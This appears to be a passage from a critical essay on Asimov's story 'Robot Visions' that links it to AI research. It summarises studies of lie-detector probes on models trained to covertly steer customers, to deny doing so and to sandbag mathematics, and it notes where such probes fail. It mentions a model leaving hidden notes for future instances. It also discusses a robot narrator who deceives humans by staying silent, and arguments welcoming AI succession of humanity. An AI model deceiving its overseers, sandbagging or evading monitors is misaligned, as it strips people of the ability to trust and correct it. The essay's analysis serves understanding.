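The probes' failures resemble Archie's case more than their successes do. One model was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free service. At a setting that wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when serving free users, the model may in some sense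 believe that it has no such goal. They offer a similar explanation for the 63 per cent, which came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The altered Archie would presumably escape detection for the same reason. They write that their probes can "only be as accurate as the model's own belief", and they do not try to catch statements that are misleading but true.

Other work from late 2026 is less encouraging. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight earlier probes tracked truth or something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience instead of falsehood would label the right answer false and the wrong answer true. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind.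 The researchers also built a new probe, which passed all three.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) tested six detectors on four openly available models. When set to flag only 1 per cent of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model. These detectors were simpler than FAR.AI's and the models were different, so the two results are compatible. Still, nobody in late 2026 could attach instruments to an unfamiliar model and announce, as the Temporalists do, that it cannot be lying.

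The narrator's letter has a loose parallel in AI testing. Anthropic reported in a 2025 system card that an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model, under test, left hidden notes for future instances of itself.

The comparison does not hold for training. In Asimov's story, engineers design positronic brains and know in advance how a lie would appear in one. The narrator deliberately alters a single robot by hand. Language models learn their behaviour, including any habit of lying, in training, and further training might teach them to lie in ways that a given detector misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, and they regard doing so as an important next step.

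The motives in the story also differ from those in much of the research, which is about models that might lie to hide goals their developers would not accept. The narrator believes he is acting for humanity's good, and the people of 2230 may believe the same of themselves. A well-meant lie would count against a model on MASK just as a selfish one would, and neither MASK nor a probe for false statements would detect the narrator's silence.

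## Whether robots replace humanity in the story, and whether that would be good

The narrator never sees 2230, but he infers from one conversation with Archie and later reflection that robots have replaced humanity by then. He decides that this may be a good thing. Asimov had considered both ideas in his essays, several of which he reprinted in the same book, and a few people in AI now hold a view similar to the narrator's.

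### How the narrator reaches his conclusion

In the text that Wu reprinted, the narrator first asks why the population, if it fell from ten billion to one billion in two centuries, did not fall to zero. Archie describes the remaining billion as healthier, more rational and more virtuous than the people of 2030, so the narrator then wonders whether they are human. Archie saw no robots, but he would not have recognised humaniform ones.

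Finally, Archie saw no babies. The narrator admits that a stable, long-lived population on Earth would have few and guard them closely. But Archie also spent two months on the Moon, where the narrator says the population was growing, and he saw none there either. The narrator concludes that perhaps these people were "constructed rather than born".

The step from one billion to zero is the weakest. The whole world had about a billion people in 1800, so a disaster that spared that many would leave plenty to carry on. The population could also fall from ten billion to one billion without a disaster, by shrinking just over 1 per cent a year for two hundred years. If a generation lasts thirty years, an average of 1.5 children per woman would produce roughly that decline, and many countries were already below that figure in the 2020s. People might well remember such a long decline as "a sad time".

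The argument from virtue relies on Archie's judgment, and he is bound to think well of anyone he takes for human. The narrator points this out, yet a few lines later calls the hosts' virtue "quite clear" from Archie's picture of them. Archie's more concrete observations, such as the absence of illness and war, are better evidence, but the story offers ways to explain some of them even if the hosts are human. The people of 2230 use genetic engineering to bring back lost animals, and they could have used it on themselves. They could also have given up robots by choice, as the human Settlers do in *Robots and Empire*.

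The missing babies are much stronger evidence, and the narrator could have relied on them more. Even if people in 2230 lived for two hundred years, a stable population of a billion would need about five million births a year, so about one person in a hundred would be under two. Archie travelled all over the globe during his five years, so he would have seen infants unless he was extraordinarily unlucky or his hosts kept them away from him.

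In Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), the long-lived humans of Solaria keep their children out of sight, on a farm that most adults would rather not think about. The detail about the Moon is also less certain than the narrator suggests. Archie said only that the numbers in space were growing and did not mention the Moon, and some of the newcomers could have been adults from Earth.

The narrator overlooks the possibility that some human beings are still alive among the robots, even though Archie couldn't have told them apart. The narrator also doesn't ask whether robots had anything to do with humanity's decline. He supposes that people died of their own "rages, hatreds, and stupidities", but Archie brought back no information about the cause.

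The narrator says that he is in a unique position to know he is right. His existence proves that engineers can build a robot that Archie will take for a man, but not that such robots will replace humanity. He also has a stake in the answer, because his theory makes him the forerunner of everyone alive in 2230. He remarks that the Temporalists believed Archie because they wanted to, and he may believe his theory for the same reason.

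Asimov Reviews treats robots replacing humanity as part of the story's plot, and most readers will probably agree, since a twist like this one usually gives the solution. It is a good guess, but the babies are almost the only evidence for it.

### The argument for keeping quiet

The narrator decides against telling the world, or even the Temporalists. They probably wouldn't believe him. If they did, he expects that the thought of being replaced would enrage them so much that they would destroy every robot and refuse to build more. On this view, his silence does people no harm, because if he spoke, the conditions that were going to destroy humanity would remain and people would die out anyway, with no robots to succeed them.

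If extinction is unavoidable, the argument is hard to answer. But the narrator doesn't know what the catastrophe will be, so he can't judge whether people could prevent it. The Temporalists originally planned to find out by making shorter trips and then to change the future, which the narrator himself says is not fixed. His argument requires people to be unable to save themselves but able to wipe out the robots. Both could be true, since smashing machines is easier than curing hatred. But that is a lot to assume when billions of lives depend on it, and a single war or plague might be easier to stop than he thinks.

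He also considers only two options, telling everything and telling nothing. He could have said he doubted whether humans would survive, without saying who he thought had replaced them. That would have put the robots in much less danger. It might also have sent the Temporalists back to their time machine, and he doesn't want that, because people who saved themselves might never make way for robots.

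This is an odd position for a robot, because the First Law forbids him to let human beings come to harm through inaction, and he thinks they are all going to die out. Yet he never mentions the First Law. Asimov's earlier robots suggest two excuses. Nestor 10 persuaded his fellow robots that a doomed rescue saves nobody, and the narrator similarly claims that a warning would be useless. Herbie would have kept quiet to spare people's feelings. Neither excuse is very good if a warning might work.

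The Zeroth Law, which puts humanity ahead of individuals, seems to come closer to justifying the narrator's actions, since it allowed Giskard to sacrifice the Earth. But Giskard was trying to keep the human race going, whereas the narrator expects it to end and tries to protect the course of events in which it does.

The last sentence of the story hints at why the narrator could be calm about a future without human beings. He writes that "the future of humanity" depends on him and on others of his kind. If there will be no human beings, "humanity" must by then mean the robots, or the civilisation that they carry on. The Georges reach a similar conclusion by argument in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", whereas the narrator seems to reach it by using the word loosely. If he counts the robots as humanity, the Zeroth Law requires him to protect them, and his calm makes sense. This is frightening,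 because a robot that can decide who belongs to humanity can obey the Zeroth Law while every human being dies.

The same redefinition would help explain the peace of 2230. The First and Second Laws concern only human beings, so if none were left, a robot would have only the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. That hardly accounts for the gentle society Archie describes. But if the robots regard one another as human, the First Law stops them from hurting each other.

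Another possibility is that the narrator's makers left the Laws out. In the essay "The Robot as Enemy?", Asimov stresses that a robot has the Laws only if its designers put them in. He feared that people might omit them from robot guards and weapons, and hoped that the resulting accidents would teach everyone the Laws' value. But the narrator's instinctive urge to volunteer in place of the Temporalists suggests that he has at least the First Law.

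### What Asimov thought about being replaced

In his essays, Asimov wavered about robots replacing humanity. In "The Machine and the Robot" (1978), he argues that people fear being replaced by machines more than being injured by them, since most people escape injury and enjoy the machines' benefits. He connects the fear of being replaced with death, since people grow old and their children take their places.

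Asimov's example is the Greek god Cronus, who swallowed his children to stop them from overthrowing him, but whose son Zeus overthrew him anyway. He adds, in what he calls a cynical comment, that Zeus was the better ruler. Intelligent machines might likewise supplant people and deserve to, because they would advance the effort to understand the universe much further than people could.

That is close to the case the narrator makes in the story, which was published twelve years later. Each human generation replaces the last without ending the species, so the comparison with children, though appealing, fails at an important point.

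Asimov had been even more provocative in 1977, in "Our Intelligent Tools", where he wrote that he had never heard of any theoretical limit to how intelligent a computer could become. He reasoned that a genius's brain is only a complicated arrangement of atoms, and that if a computer's parts were cruder, engineers could compensate by making it bigger. An electrical signal could cross a computer six hundred kilometres wide in the time a nerve impulse takes to cross a brain.

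Asimov saw no reason why such machines wouldn't replace people. He thought that, being intelligent, they might be kind enough to let people dwindle away naturally, or keep a few as pets or on reserves. He wrote that the real danger might be that computers would not replace people soon enough, considering what people were doing to themselves.

Renstrom ends her article on the collection, *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, with a line from this essay: "Maybe it is time we were replaced." She leaves out the footnote in which Asimov warns that he offered the idea only as something to think about, and that he takes a completely different view in "Intelligences Together", another essay in the book.

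In that essay, Asimov denies that intelligence is a single quantity, like temperature, on which computers could overtake people. He was very good at writing and hopeless at repairing things, which he says made him neither a genius nor an imbecile. Brains are the product of more than three billion years of evolution, and computers of about forty years of deliberate design in quite different materials, so he expected their abilities to stay different. Computers would get better at memory and calculation, people would remain better at intuition and at seeing a problem as a whole, and the two would achieve more together than either could alone.

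This depends on his belief that people would probably never be able to program a computer to have insight, because they had no idea how. That belief has dated badly. Language models now write essays, and choosing the right words for an essay was one of his own examples of intelligence. Their developers trained them to do this without first finding out how insight works. People and machines may still have different strengths, but his argument doesn't guarantee that people will always have something to add.

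It is a little strange that Asimov, who believed in this partnership, wrote "Robot Visions", because the story contains a good example of one. The narrator makes the remarks that lead to time travel, and the Temporalists turn them into mathematics and a working machine, which neither could have done alone. But the narrator then decides the most important question without them. He never considers that robots and people might both be alive in 2230, or that the robots might look after the people. Asimov had suggested something like the second possibility in "The Laws of Robotics", another essay in the book, where he wondered whether very intelligent machines would protect people out of kindness, without needing the Laws.

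### Succession since *Mind Children*

The replacement of humanity by intelligent machines that carry on its civilisation is now often called succession. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended it in *Mind Children* (1988), two years before Asimov's story appeared. Human beings inherit culture as well as genes, he argued, and they keep more and more of it outside their bodies, above all in computers. The culture still depends on living people, but machines do more each year to maintain it. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete", and culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next. (The phrase alludes to a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, in which the genes of living things took over from an earlier form of heredity in clay crystals.)

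Moravec and the narrator agree about what matters in an inheritance. The people of 2230, with their museums and libraries, are the sort of heirs Moravec had in mind. But in Moravec's account machines take over by becoming more capable, without the catastrophe that ends humanity in the narrator's future. Leithauser (1989), reviewing the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, pointed out that while many popular books were recording the loss of species, Moravec was looking forward to a new branch on the tree of life.

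Moravec also hoped that people could transfer their minds into machines and take part in what came next. By the end of the 1990s he was predicting a long and comfortable retirement for humanity. According to The Futurist (1999), he thought it could begin as early as 2050, with robots doing all the work, though people might come to resemble pets or animals in a nature preserve. Asimov had used the same two comparisons in 1977. Moravec's future is kinder to the people already alive than the narrator's.

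The narrator never asks whether the robots of 2230 feel anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a brilliant technological civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he called a "Disneyland without children". The phrase fits Asimov's future almost literally, since the people of 2230 have turned Manhattan into a museum and there are no children in sight. The robots do seem to have feelings. Archie thought they were amused by him and proud of Manhattan, and the narrator says he is delighted to work with the Temporalists. But a robot built to pass for human would behave this way whether or not it felt anything. If nobody in 2230 is conscious, it is hard to say what the narrator has saved other than a record of the human race.

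Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or agreed plan that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton said that people could choose to see these machines as their offspring and be proud of them, much as the narrator writes, "We had a right to feel proud." Like Moravec, he drops the narrator's premise that people must first destroy themselves. Even if he is right at every step, his argument shows only that succession will happen, and whether anyone should welcome it depends on what the successors are like.

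Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, uses the narrator's phrase "worthy successor", perhaps by coincidence, for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would prefer it to humanity as the being that decides the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. So he accepts the narrator's premise that a good enough heir could justify the handover, but he sets a higher standard, which kindness and restored forests would not meet. Nobody knows how to apply this standard, because there is no reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

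Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague and a critic of such views, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) that they spread partly because they are comforting. People who believe that AI is both unstoppable and dangerous are under strain, and thinking that their replacement is noble or inevitable relieves it. The narrator is a good example, since he concludes that the human race will die out and talks of pride a few paragraphs later, though an idea can be comforting and still be true.

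*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, offers a stronger objection to the narrator. It argues that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments little by little, without any machine attacking them, as AI takes over the work that now makes those institutions depend on people. This challenges the narrator's premise that people ruin themselves and robots merely inherit what is left, because the "sad time" might have been the handover itself. The First Law would rule out a massacre, but it might not stop well-meaning machines from letting people dwindle, a possibility Asimov had imagined in 1977.
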